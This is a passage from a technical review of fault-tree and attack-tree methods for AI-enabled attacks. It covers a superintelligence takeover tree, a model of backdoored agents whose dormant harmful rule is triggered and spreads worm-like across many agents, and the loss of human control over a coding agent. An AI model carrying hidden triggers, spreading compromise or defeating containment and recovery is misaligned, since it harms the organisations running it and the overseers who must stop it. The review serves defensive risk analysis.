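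This changes which improvements matter. Raising the weaker alternative from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the total to 0.525 in the fault tree but has no effect in the attack tree, because the attacker gains from the weaker alternative only once it overtakes the stronger one. The importance measures in the previous section assumed that the total changes linearly with each probability, which is not true under this rule.

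Neither rule is always right. An attacker who can try the second option after the first fails gets closer to 0.455, if the first attempt did not alert the defenders. The compute budget of an attack pipeline therefore affects both which formula applies and the numbers that go into it.

Budde and colleagues add that the probabilities of attack steps are very hard to know. Engineers can estimate how often a type of pump breaks, but an unknown vulnerability can make an attack much more likely than anyone thought. Attack trees therefore often use other quantities, such as cost or the skill required. Times can also combine differently in attack trees than in fault trees. The parts of a machine all wear at once, so the time until all of them have failed is the time the last one takes to fail, but a lone attacker may have to do one thing after another, so the times add up.

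Brown and Cox (2011) raise a deeper objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*: the attacker may know things that the defender's experts do not. In their example, an attacker can choose plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending only against B.

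Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, and otherwise the attacker tries A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. If research can change the attacker's estimate of the odds only slightly, the conventional advice is correct. The success probabilities known to the defender are the same in both cases, so the defender can't choose between the two defences from those probabilities alone. Brown and Cox recommend considering the whole range of probabilities the attacker might act on, and choosing the defence that does best in the worst case.

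They also describe attackers who read the defender's analysis. If these attackers avoid whatever the experts rank as most likely, the ranking becomes wrong. Ranking the layers of an attack pipeline has the same problem, since attackers can use a published finding that one layer is the limit to decide where to invest. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* likewise judged that event trees, which work forwards from an initial event through its possible consequences, are insufficient on their own for modelling terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries.

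### Early uses on AI

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a different kind of adversary, an AI far more intelligent than people that seizes control from them. The scenario begins with a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself repeatedly. Near the top of the tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

- self-improvement can lead to superintelligence
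- people build a seed AI
- containment fails
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail
- the AI does not make its own goals safe
- nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely

Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent the catastrophe, although nobody can change the first, which is a fact about the world. Barrett and Baum also added possible interventions, such as review boards for risky research. They treated each condition as simply true or false because they considered many parameters highly uncertain. Their tree therefore organises disagreements about the scenario but does not show which condition is least likely to hold.

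Security practitioners have begun to teach the method for AI agents. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, included it in the programmes of two conferences in 2026. In the Vienna session, OWASP's *2001* (2026), participants were to treat HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a modern agent, draw attack trees for it, and translate them into fault trees with minimal cut sets and rough probabilities. The November programme from OWASP (2026) lists "Modelling for Agentic Failure", a talk in which Vukmirovic (2026) proposed using minimal cut sets to choose controls and tests for agents.

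According to Vukmirovic's abstract, attack trees show the routes to a bad outcome, and fault tree analysis shows which to close first. But the two kinds of tree are equivalent in their basic form, so any order of priority has to come from the probabilities or costs the analyst adds. Because the abstracts report no results, they are evidence of practitioners' interest in the method but not of its effectiveness.

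### Matsuoka's model of compromised agents

The closest published application of cut set analysis to AI agents is *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), by Satoshi Matsuoka of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science. It considers a scenario named after Order 66, the command in the Star Wars films that turns an army against those it had protected. In the scenario, many organisations run similar AI agents containing a hidden harmful rule that does nothing until a later signal activates it. The top event is destructive action across a large population of agents, with damage that the defenders fail to contain.

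Six conditions are common to every version of the scenario:

| Symbol | Condition |
|---|---|
| I | A hidden harmful rule is present |
| D | The rule survives until it is needed |
| T | Something the agent observes activates the rule |
| A | The scaffolding or another gatekeeper grants the agent an effective action |
| W | An important target is within reach of that action |
| U | Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage |

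These conditions are not enough by themselves, because the attack also has to reach many agents. Matsuoka distinguishes three routes. In the first, a widely used component already contains the rule when its developers release it, and someone later broadcasts the activating signal. In the second, clean agents pick up the rule after release, for example from shared memory, and a broadcast again activates it. In the third, compromised agents pass the problem on to other agents, as a computer worm does, so no broadcast is necessary. With words for the four events that provide reach, the whole model is

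top event = I · D · T · A · W · U · (release · broadcast + seeding · broadcast + replication)

Matsuoka's Proposition 1 lists every smallest set of events whose prevention blocks all three routes. There are eight:

- any one of I, D, T, A, W and U
- broadcast and replication together
- release, seeding and replication together

Every route contains all six common conditions, so preventing any one of them stops the attack. A defender who can't prevent any of them has to stop the attack from spreading. Preventing the broadcast closes the first two routes but leaves replication, so the defender has to prevent replication too. Alternatively, the defender can close the first two routes separately, by preventing release and seeding, and also prevent replication. The pair and the triple are both minimal, because leaving out any member keeps at least one route open.

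Matsuoka calls these eight sets minimal cut sets, a natural name for sets that cut every path through a diagram, but in reliability engineering a cut set is a set of events that together cause the top event. By the standard definitions, which *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) also uses, Matsuoka's eight sets are minimal path sets. The model has only three minimal cut sets, one for each route, with eight, eight and seven events. A reader who confused the two meanings would conclude that a hidden rule is enough to cause a catastrophe, but the model requires at least six other events as well.

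### Which controls block every route

The result is useful in practice because a defender can block all three routes without finding the hidden rule. A reliable authorisation gate outside the agent blocks them by preventing A, and recovery that the agents cannot interfere with, such as offline backups, blocks them by preventing U. Protected recovery doesn't undo the first deletion on one machine, but it stops the damage from becoming lasting or spreading across the whole population.

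Matsuoka regards some of the eight sets as more practical than others. Preventing I, D or T means establishing that no harmful rule is hidden in the model, its memory or its configuration, or that nothing will activate one, and such checks may be incomplete. It is much simpler to determine whether an agent has permission to delete a file, and ordinary software can enforce the answer. But the gate has to be independent of the agent and cover every action, so a list of permissions that the model itself interprets is not enough.

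Matsuoka then applies the model to four deployments:

| Deployment | Assumed controls | Routes left open | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local chat model | No tools, credentials, independent network access or lasting memory | None, because the model cannot act on a target | Misleading text, or disclosure through the user |
| Isolated agent with tools | Sandbox, fixed startup settings, no outgoing network or messages to other agents, restorable snapshot | None at scale, although the rule may activate locally | Damage inside a disposable workspace |
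| Networked agents with shared memory | Few, with broad tools, common credentials and no independent recovery | All three | Destructive action across many agents |
| Hardened network of agents | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, message filtering, minimal privileges, protected backups | None, with each route blocked at two or more points | Isolated failures |

All four deployments could use the same model with the same hidden rule. They differ in their scaffolding, their permissions and the protection of the target. The comparison supports the argument for evaluating whole systems, but it is a thought experiment, because Matsuoka assumes that the listed controls work and derives the consequences.

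Proposition 1 implies that a single perfect control would be enough. Matsuoka nevertheless recommends protecting both the common conditions and at least one of the sets that stop the spread. This is consistent because real controls can fail. They can also fail together. Matsuoka notes that if the agents' credentials give access to the backups, the same compromise can both cause the damage and prevent recovery. In fault tree terms, the compromise is a common cause of A and U.

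The recommendation to put an authorisation gate around the agent also assumes that the defender runs the agent. That is true in Matsuoka's scenario, where the attacker turns an organisation's own agents against it. But in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers built the scaffolding themselves. A defender can't add controls to the attacker's software, but can still restrict access to the target and protect its ability to recover.

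### Evidence for the parts and evidence for the whole

Matsuoka grades the evidence for each link in the scenario. Level A is a controlled experiment, level B an observation of a real product or system, level C a confirmed real-world incident, and level D a hypothesis. The grades of the links do not carry over to the whole chain. Parts of a chain can each have level C from separate incidents, but the whole chain gets level C only when a single real event has gone through all its defining steps.

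Evidence for every part shows that each step is possible under some conditions, which Matsuoka calls componentwise feasibility. It does not show that the steps are possible together, or that their probabilities stay the same when an attacker combines them. Dependence between the steps can change the overall probability, as it did for the three barriers in the previous section. In the evidence reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public record of an attack that completed the whole scenario.

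The same rule applies to tests of models on isolated tasks. If one model passes a test of the first stage of an attack and another passes a test of the second, it doesn't follow that any system can do both in sequence.

### Why the model does not identify a binding constraint

Proposition 1 is correct for the equation above and establishes which events are necessary for this scenario, some of them by definition. Matsuoka acknowledges that an attacker can manipulate an agent into a single harmful action without any dormant rule, so I is necessary for the Order 66 scenario but not for harm in general. A and W are necessary for a broader range of harm, because an agent that cannot act on anything important cannot damage it directly, whatever the reason for its behaviour.

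The model has no probabilities, and Matsuoka says that the expressions are not probability products. A necessary condition may already be almost certain. Suppose, with invented figures and independent events, that an agent can take an effective action with probability 0.9 and that recovery fails with probability 0.1, while the other four common conditions are nearly certain. Recovery is then the limiting condition, because making its failure certain would multiply the attacker's chance of success by ten, while making the action certain would raise it by only a ninth. If the two probabilities were swapped, the agent's authority to act would be the limiting condition, but Matsuoka's equation and the eight sets would stay the same.

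The version of Birnbaum's measure that counts combinations instead of using probabilities gives a partial ranking. Matsuoka's ten events have 1,024 combinations, and the counts are:

| Event | Combinations in which it decides the outcome |
|---|---|
| Each of the six common conditions | 22 |
| Replication | 10 |
| Broadcast | 6 |
| Release | 2 |
| Seeding | 2 |

The common conditions rank first because every route needs them, but they tie with one another, so the count does not distinguish the model from the scaffolding or the target. The count also treats every combination of events as equally likely, as if each event had a 50% chance. If all six common conditions were nearly certain and the attack hardly ever spread, the limit would be replication or one of the events at the bottom of the table.

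Matsuoka proposes an experiment to test the structure of the attack tree. Researchers would make one external control absolute, for example by removing every writable target or all outgoing network access, and then let adaptive models try to regain the missing ability by combining their other tools. If a model succeeded, either the control was incomplete or the tree lacked a route. Finding the binding constraint would take a different experiment, in which researchers improve one layer at a time and measure how much more often the whole attack succeeds.

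## Whether AI agents meet the assumptions of a fault tree

The calculations in the previous sections rest on six assumptions. The analyst can list the relevant events in advance, each event either happens or does not, and improving one part never harms the whole. The events are independent, or the analyst knows how they depend on one another. Order and timing do not matter, and the structure stays the same while the system runs. Pumps and valves meet these assumptions fairly well, but AI agents fit all of them less well. Careful definitions solve some of the problems, but dependent events and agents that find new routes are harder to deal with.

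### Listing the events in advance

Conventional risk assessment requires analysts to identify beforehand most of the ways a system can fail. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues argue that this suits a reactor better than a language model, which works on open-ended tasks, makes decisions in an opaque way and can produce output that hides its errors. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) mentions agents that misread a tool's output, get stuck in a loop or rely on outdated information about the files on a computer. Researchers can catalogue such faults only after someone has seen them.

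If the analyst leaves out a way of causing the top event, the calculated probability is too low. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models of AI risk may therefore give only a lower bound, which can help compare interventions but cannot show that a system is safe. An omission can also hide the limiting part, as the overlooked common cause did in the three-barrier example.

One remedy is to search by category instead of starting from familiar scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others in which assessors go through a system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, what it can access and the areas it could affect. They ask how each of these could act as a bottleneck and how it interacts with the others.

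A tree for an attack pipeline is also easier to complete near the top than near the bottom. Any AI-assisted attack needs a model, access to a target, and some way for the model to act, just as every route in Matsuoka's model needs the same six conditions. The analyst can list these requirements without knowing every way of meeting them. The missing branches are mostly under the OR gates lower down, and without them it is difficult to estimate the probability of the broad events above.

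### Events that happen or do not

*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) gives a formal definition in which every basic event has the value 0 or 1, and these values determine whether the top event is 0 or 1. The paper's example is a canal lock in Utrecht that fails to open for migrating fish if the electricity fails, or if neither the public nor the operator acts. Each of these events is easy to treat as either happening or not happening.

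The output of an AI agent may be partly right. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that extracts a chemical's official hazard statements from a web page. Three models read the same page, and the system keeps each statement that at least two of them report. If one model omits the first statement and another omits the second, both have failed, but the final list is still complete. If both omit the same statement, it is missing from the final list. A tree with one yes-or-no event per model cannot distinguish these cases. Tunctürk and colleagues count any two model failures as a system failure, which is pessimistic. A tree with a separate event for each statement would be more accurate, but much larger.

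The same problem arises between the stages of an attack, because one stage may pass on an incomplete or wrong result that looks normal. The next stage may correct the error, repeat it or turn it into a different one. An evaluator can still use yes-or-no events by defining success, before the test, as a result that the next stage can use.

The right definition of failure depends on the purpose. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and counts it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and refers the matter to a person. This suits a company that wants a dependable product, but for an attacker, a lucky guess works as well as a sound argument. Tests based on the two definitions can therefore give different probabilities of success for the same model.

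### Improvements that make the whole worse

A standard fault tree has only AND and OR gates, so it cannot represent an event that prevents the top event. Caltais and colleagues call such trees *coherent*, meaning that once a set of failures has brought the system down, further failures cannot bring it back up. In a fault tree of an attack, an improvement in any layer therefore either helps the attacker or makes no difference.

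Agents do not always behave this way. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan. Similarly, in Liu and Han's comparison of harnesses, a harness that beat a rival with one model could trail its rivals with another. A harness that is better on average can therefore make a particular system worse.

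Redefining the events often restores coherence. The problem with plans disappears if the tree has separate events for having no misleading plan and having a good plan. An agent with a bad plan then meets neither condition, an agent without a plan meets the first, and an agent with a good plan meets both. For models and harnesses, the analyst could use a single event, "this model works well in this harness". But that merges two layers, so the tree can no longer show which one is the limiting layer.

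The analyst could also add a NOT gate. The cut sets would then have to include events that must *not* occur, and an event's Birnbaum value could be negative. A negative value for a new harness would mean that adopting it lowers the chance of success.

In the hazard-statement study, the vote of three models did not clearly outperform the best model alone, because two weaker models can outvote a better one. This does not violate coherence, since improving any of the three models can only help the vote. Moving from one model to a vote adds parts rather than improving one, which changes the structure, so Tunctürk and colleagues needed a separate calculation for each design.

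### Dependence between events

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the independence assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They ran 18,000 trials in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results with ordinary code rather than a model. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the association between their failures. Choosing that model from a different company made no significant further difference.

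Agents can also fail together because they communicate. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share the same blind spots, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors during a discussion. An analyst could find the risk of monoculture collapse by checking which parts use the same model, much as analysts using the 1981 handbook check for a shared manufacturer, but conformity bias may appear only when the agents work together.

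One model may carry out several stages of an attack pipeline. Jackson and colleagues expect a model's abilities at different stages to be highly correlated, and say that the usual assumption of independence is rarely justified. But estimating every correlation quickly becomes impractical, because the number of pairs grows from ten for five quantities to 45 for ten.

If the events share a known cause, the analyst can calculate the result separately for each state of that cause and then combine the answers. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) does this for fault trees that share components. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that a model suits a particular target. If it does, each of two stages succeeds 90% of the time, and if it does not, each succeeds 10% of the time. Each stage then has an overall success rate of 50%. Independence would suggest a 25% chance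 that both succeed, but the correct figure is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

If the two events are alternative attempts at the same stage and one success is enough, assuming independence instead overstates the attacker's chance of success. It gives 75%, while the correct figure is 59%, because a model that does not suit the target will probably fail both times. The assumption can therefore make a long chain look too hard for the attacker and repeated attempts look too useful.

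Attempts may also become more likely to succeed over time. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker whose first 100 phishing attempts fail can use what it learned from them in the next attempt. If it does, treating the attempts as independent and identical underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. A persistent blind spot has the opposite effect, so an evaluator has to measure what happens when the same system tries again.

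When the shared cause is unknown, reliability engineers often add a common-cause term. Tunctürk and colleagues assume that some fraction of the strongest model's failures has a cause that disables all three models, and treat the remaining failures as independent. They gave the models nine substances ten times each. For substances with at least two hazard statements, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the second in 7 of 69 and the third in 30 of 70. If these failures were independent, both weaker models would fail in about three runs, and the vote would fail each time, but it failed only once.

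In this small sample, different models therefore showed no sign of the strong positive dependence that Bhardwaj and colleagues found between copies of one model. The common-cause term also made little difference, because it applied to the strongest model's failures, which were rare. Raising the shared fraction of those failures from none to all increased the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The term could not represent a weakness common to the other two models.

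Analysts can also calculate a range without modeling dependence, as for the three barriers. If four stages each succeed 75% of the time, the chance that all four succeed could be as low as zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow this range by measuring how often components succeed or fail together and finding the minimum overall reliability consistent with those measurements. On data from a four-stage system, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised this minimum from about 25% to 41%.

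They also prove that fitting a standard model of dependence can be misleading. If the model is wrong, more data narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. Evaluators who want to combine stages therefore need results for those stages from the same runs.

### Order and timing

An ordinary AND gate ignores the order of its inputs. The stages of an attack do have an order, but for a simple sequence the analyst can build it into the probabilities. For three stages A, B and C, the chance of completing all of them is

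P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

This product is correct even if the stages depend on one another, but it is less reliable for predicting the effect of an improvement. A better model might pass the first stage on better-defended targets, where the later stages are harder. The later probabilities would then fall, and multiplying the new first-stage probability by the old later ones would overestimate the gain.

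*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) notes that ordinary fault trees cannot faithfully represent spare parts that stay switched off until something fails. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey, Dugan and others invented *dynamic fault trees* in the early 1990s to overcome such limitations. The output of their priority-AND gate, as defined in *One Net Fits All* (2018), occurs only if the inputs fail in order from left to right. Other gates represent spares, fixed sequences and failures that trigger further failures. In 2009, Khand adapted several of these gates to attack trees.

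*Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation* (2024) models a backup power system with two of these gates. The main supply counts as failed only if the battery fails before the mains does, and the generators cannot fail until the system switches them on. An ordinary tree would also count a harmless sequence as failure, the one in which the mains fails first and the battery takes over.

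Dynamic trees take a lot of computation to analyse. The usual method tracks every possible state of the system. The number of states doubles with each added yes-or-no event, and grows further if the analyst also tracks the order of events. In the power example, one technique became impractically slow when the researchers followed sequences of events beyond a depth of 12. The analyst also needs to know how long each event takes, and such data are scarce for attacks.

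The stage at which an agent stops in a failed run is not necessarily the one that limits it, because the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* warns that inspecting just the last few steps can miss the root cause.

### Retries, new routes and changing systems

Agents can repeat a failed step, change their plan or switch to another tool. Repairable fault trees cover some of this behaviour. In *A compositional semantics for Repairable Fault Trees with general distributions* (2019), a spare gate replaces a failed part with one of several alternatives and fails only if none is available. If the original part recovers, the gate releases the spare. An agent's fixed list of fallback options would work the same way. But the analyst has to draw every spare in advance, and an agent may use one that is not in the tree.

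A Markov model is another way to represent retries. It consists of a set of states and the chances of moving from one to another, which depend only on the current state. Suppose each attempt at a stage succeeds 10% of the time, leads to detection and exclusion 30% of the time, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. The chance of eventual success is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25

If the defenders double the chance of detection to 60%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding falls to about 14%, although each attempt is as likely to succeed as before. A tree that used the 10% success rate of a single attempt would leave out both the benefit of retrying and the effect of better detection. But the Markov calculation assumes that the odds are the same on every attempt, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from failure.

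Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, use a Markov model for AI agents instead of a tree of yes-or-no events. The system can be safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or catastrophic, and the model also records whether its condition is observable. They measure the effectiveness of the controls by comparing the probability of a catastrophe within a given time under baseline conditions and with the controls:

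K = P(catastrophe at baseline) / P(catastrophe with the controls)

For a simulated warehouse robot over three quarters of a second, K was 1.53 and the probability with controls was 51%, which implies a baseline of about 77%. Karim and colleagues then weakened one control at a time, which is similar to searching for a binding constraint from the defender's side. The robot's risk increased most when response or detection was weak. For an agent that processes loan documents, weak detection had the largest effect.

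Karim and colleagues have not calibrated the model with operational data, so their results show how the calculation works, not how real robots or banks behave. They also calculate K for one failure path at a time, chosen beforehand. In the model, the system can move back and forth between compromised and recovered, but if an agent finds a different path, that path needs a separate model.

Even with these extensions, analysts still need to revise the analysis. Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of one likely attack against one assumed defence, whereas attackers and defenders can respond to each other within hours. Analysts can build these responses into the model, but this requires many more estimates. Alternatively, they can use a simpler model and update it frequently. The workshop participants generally agreed that a substantial change in the evidence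 should trigger an update, such as the release of a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack campaign. To make such updates possible, analysts would record the assumption and evidence behind each number. Some participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up with the updates.

Pan and colleagues apply a similar rule to reliability tests. Evidence about a system is valid only for the configuration tested, so a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow requires retesting whatever it affects. They would treat each lasting change that a system makes to itself as a new version. An attacker's system may change without defenders knowing, so any published ranking of its layers can go out of date.

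### Accidents without a failed component

In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The result is wrong, but no single component appears to have failed. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical power cut managed by two agents. One reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The other interprets this as "repaired" and tells the public to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. Reid and colleagues conclude that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together, and recommend testing them together in stages, starting with simulations.

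In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI company could lose control of a coding agent it uses internally, meaning that people could no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not use fault trees because they think the method traces an outcome to the failure of individual parts and so misses dangers that arise from interactions. They also argue that a fault tree assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

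They also reject numerical risk models, because there is no established way to divide a loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from and no mature test of a model's propensity to cause one. They acknowledge that cyberattacks are different, because analysts have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of threat data. Their objection to numbers is therefore much weaker for the attack pipelines considered here than for a loss of control, but their objection about interactions applies to both.

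Carlucci and colleagues used three other methods. One of them, *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), describes a system as a hierarchy of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. The analyst asks how each command could be unsafe, for example because it is missing, mistimed or stopped too soon. STPA grew out of Nancy Leveson's accident model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that this model attributes most accidents in complex software systems to unsafe interactions and inadequate control among parts that work as designed. In the coding-agent scenario, Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to find that a command to stop the agent could come too late. The people in charge recognise the need to stop it, but a slow decision procedure or a delayed signal makes the command useless.

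*Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis* (STECA) applies similar ideas to a description of how a system is meant to operate. The analyst checks whether the control loops are complete, whether someone is responsible for each task, and whether the controllers coordinate. Carlucci and colleagues compiled such a description from companies' published safety documents and legislation, and found about 50 points to question. For instance, the documents included a role that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it, though such a role may exist without appearing in public documents. An analyst looking for failed components would not raise this question, because a missing responsibility is not a component.

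Analysts use the *Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (FRAM) to model work as connected activities and examine what happens when several vary within their normal range at the same time. In the scenario, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that rarely find anything, and reviewers have to check more and more code. Each adjustment is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressures, so separate safeguards may begin to miss the same problems.

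A fault tree could include some of these findings once the analyst knows about them. The analyst can model a stop command that comes too late as a basic event, and pressures that weaken several safeguards together as a common cause. Gradual drift is harder to model because the analyst has to decide at what point a safeguard counts as failed. The three methods are useful mainly because they direct attention to problems that someone looking for broken parts would probably overlook.

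STPA and FRAM do not identify a binding constraint. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards, because a ranking would require data that only the companies have. They also note that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, rather than an opponent working against the controls. That makes FRAM unsuitable as the main method for analyzing an attack. An analyst could still use STPA to find events and then rank them in a fault tree.

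### Scenario-based models and Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches to numerical modeling. One estimates the risk of specific scenarios, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a version of it. The other uses a Bayesian network to decide whether a risk has crossed a threshold.

| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
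| Starting point | A particular kind of attacker, target and method | Factors that together determine the level of risk |
| Structure | Frequency of attempts, chance of completing the steps, size of the harm | Linked events whose probabilities depend on one another |
| Use of evidence | Experts convert benchmark results into estimates, and a simulation combines them | New test results or incidents update the probabilities |
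| Typical result | A range for the expected yearly damage | The probability of crossing a threshold that triggers an audit or a pause |
| Main difficulty | Chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk | Many probabilities to estimate, and no feedback loops |

Scenarios are easier to relate to real attacks, and their steps can reveal a bottleneck among the stages. A Bayesian network better represents the difference between stages and layers. The AI model can be a single node that influences several stages, so a better model raises all their probabilities together. Defences can also be nodes.

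But if a yes-or-no event depends on ten others, the analyst may have to provide a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

The experts at the workshop did not agree on a single best structure and expected the field to need several models for different questions. Deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold may require a cautious upper estimate, while choosing between defences may only require ranking them correctly. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree about the yearly damage from attacks and still agree on which intervention would reduce it most. For finding the limiting layer, this agreement is more useful than a precise total, but it is weaker evidence if both models make the same questionable assumption, such as that the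 stages are independent.

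## Expert estimates of which attack stage is the bottleneck

Attackers rarely report their failures, so there is little public data on how often each stage of an attack succeeds, and researchers have asked security experts instead. Google DeepMind asked experts how much each stage costs, and SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, asked how likely each stage is to succeed. The answers differ most on the preparations before an attack, which were the largest expense in DeepMind's study but no obstacle in SaferAI's.

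### Bottlenecks measured by cost

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make expensive stages cheap. They propose tracking the price of each stage across a "basket" of typical attacks, as economists track inflation.

To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had recorded in over 20 countries, along with databases of past incidents. They settled on seven types of attack:

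- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a service with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which targets the database behind a website
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about

The recorded attempts show where attackers tried to use AI, but not where they had been stuck or whether AI got them any further. Many attempts were fairly mundane, such as researching a target's background or getting help with a script. The researchers also favoured types of attack that AI seemed likely to help with, so the basket is not a neutral sample of cyberattacks.

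The researchers drew up a first list of bottlenecks from real breaches that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, had reconstructed in detail, and then checked the list with a survey. For the survey, they chose thirteen very damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds, and recruited ten offensive security experts from Google. Each expert received stage-by-stage descriptions of two attacks and estimated the working days and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. Seven attacks had two reviewers, who could revise their figures after reading each other's reasoning. The other six had one reviewer and anonymous feedback from a second expert.

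Rodriguez and colleagues converted the working days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
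| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

For an attacker who is short of money or staff, these shares are a reasonable guide to which stage is the bottleneck. If weaponisation became free, the same budget would pay for about 1.56 times as many attacks (1/0.64), compared with only 1.03 times as many if installation became free.

The 10% threshold is low, however, because if an attack's cost were spread evenly over the seven stages, each would account for 14% and count as a bottleneck. One unusual case, SolarWinds, also changes the averages. Without it, the average cost of actions on objectives falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share falls from 18% to 11%.

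A more serious problem is that the survey covers only famous attacks, nearly all of which achieved a great deal. A stage that stops most attackers may look easy in the few cases where someone got past it. The experts also knew which approach had worked, so their estimates may leave out the effort spent on approaches that failed.

### Testing a model on the costly stages

Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on skills related to these bottlenecks. They used 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to find text hidden in a practice system, and allowed the model up to 30 commands per challenge. The model solved 11 of the 50: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones.

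The model's success rate was 40% in operational security (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in reconnaissance and 6.25% in exploitation. If each challenge belongs to only one of these groups, the percentages correspond to 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. The gap between reconnaissance and exploitation would then mean very little, since the model would have solved one challenge in each. The groups may also have differed in difficulty. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model did better at operational security because those challenges depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. In the other groups, it often made simple syntax errors or got stuck trying small variations of a failed approach.

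These March 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. On Cybench, another set of capture-the-flag tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks Anthropic gave it later that year, and newer models are far stronger. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of the time mostly offered attackers speed and scale rather than new abilities, but this conclusion depends on the model they tested.

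The framework requires measuring how much a model reduces the resources needed for each stage, but the published scores are success rates. Turning a 30% success rate in malware development into an estimate of the resources saved on weaponisation still takes judgement. The researchers ran the model in two scaffolds, their own and one from the company that supplied the challenges, but they report a single set of scores. The results therefore don't show how far each failure was due to the model or the scaffold.

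### Multiplying the stages of an attack

SaferAI and its partners estimated probabilities instead of costs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine scenarios, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. In each one, the expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers considered using attack trees to calculate the chance of success, but decided against it because a tree for one network would not represent the variety of real networks, data on specific network designs are sparse, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers. They instead chose a simple chain of *tactics* from MITRE's catalogue of attacks, which divides an attack into 14 broad objectives such as gaining access or stealing data. A tactic is in the chain only if failing at it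 would make the whole attack fail.

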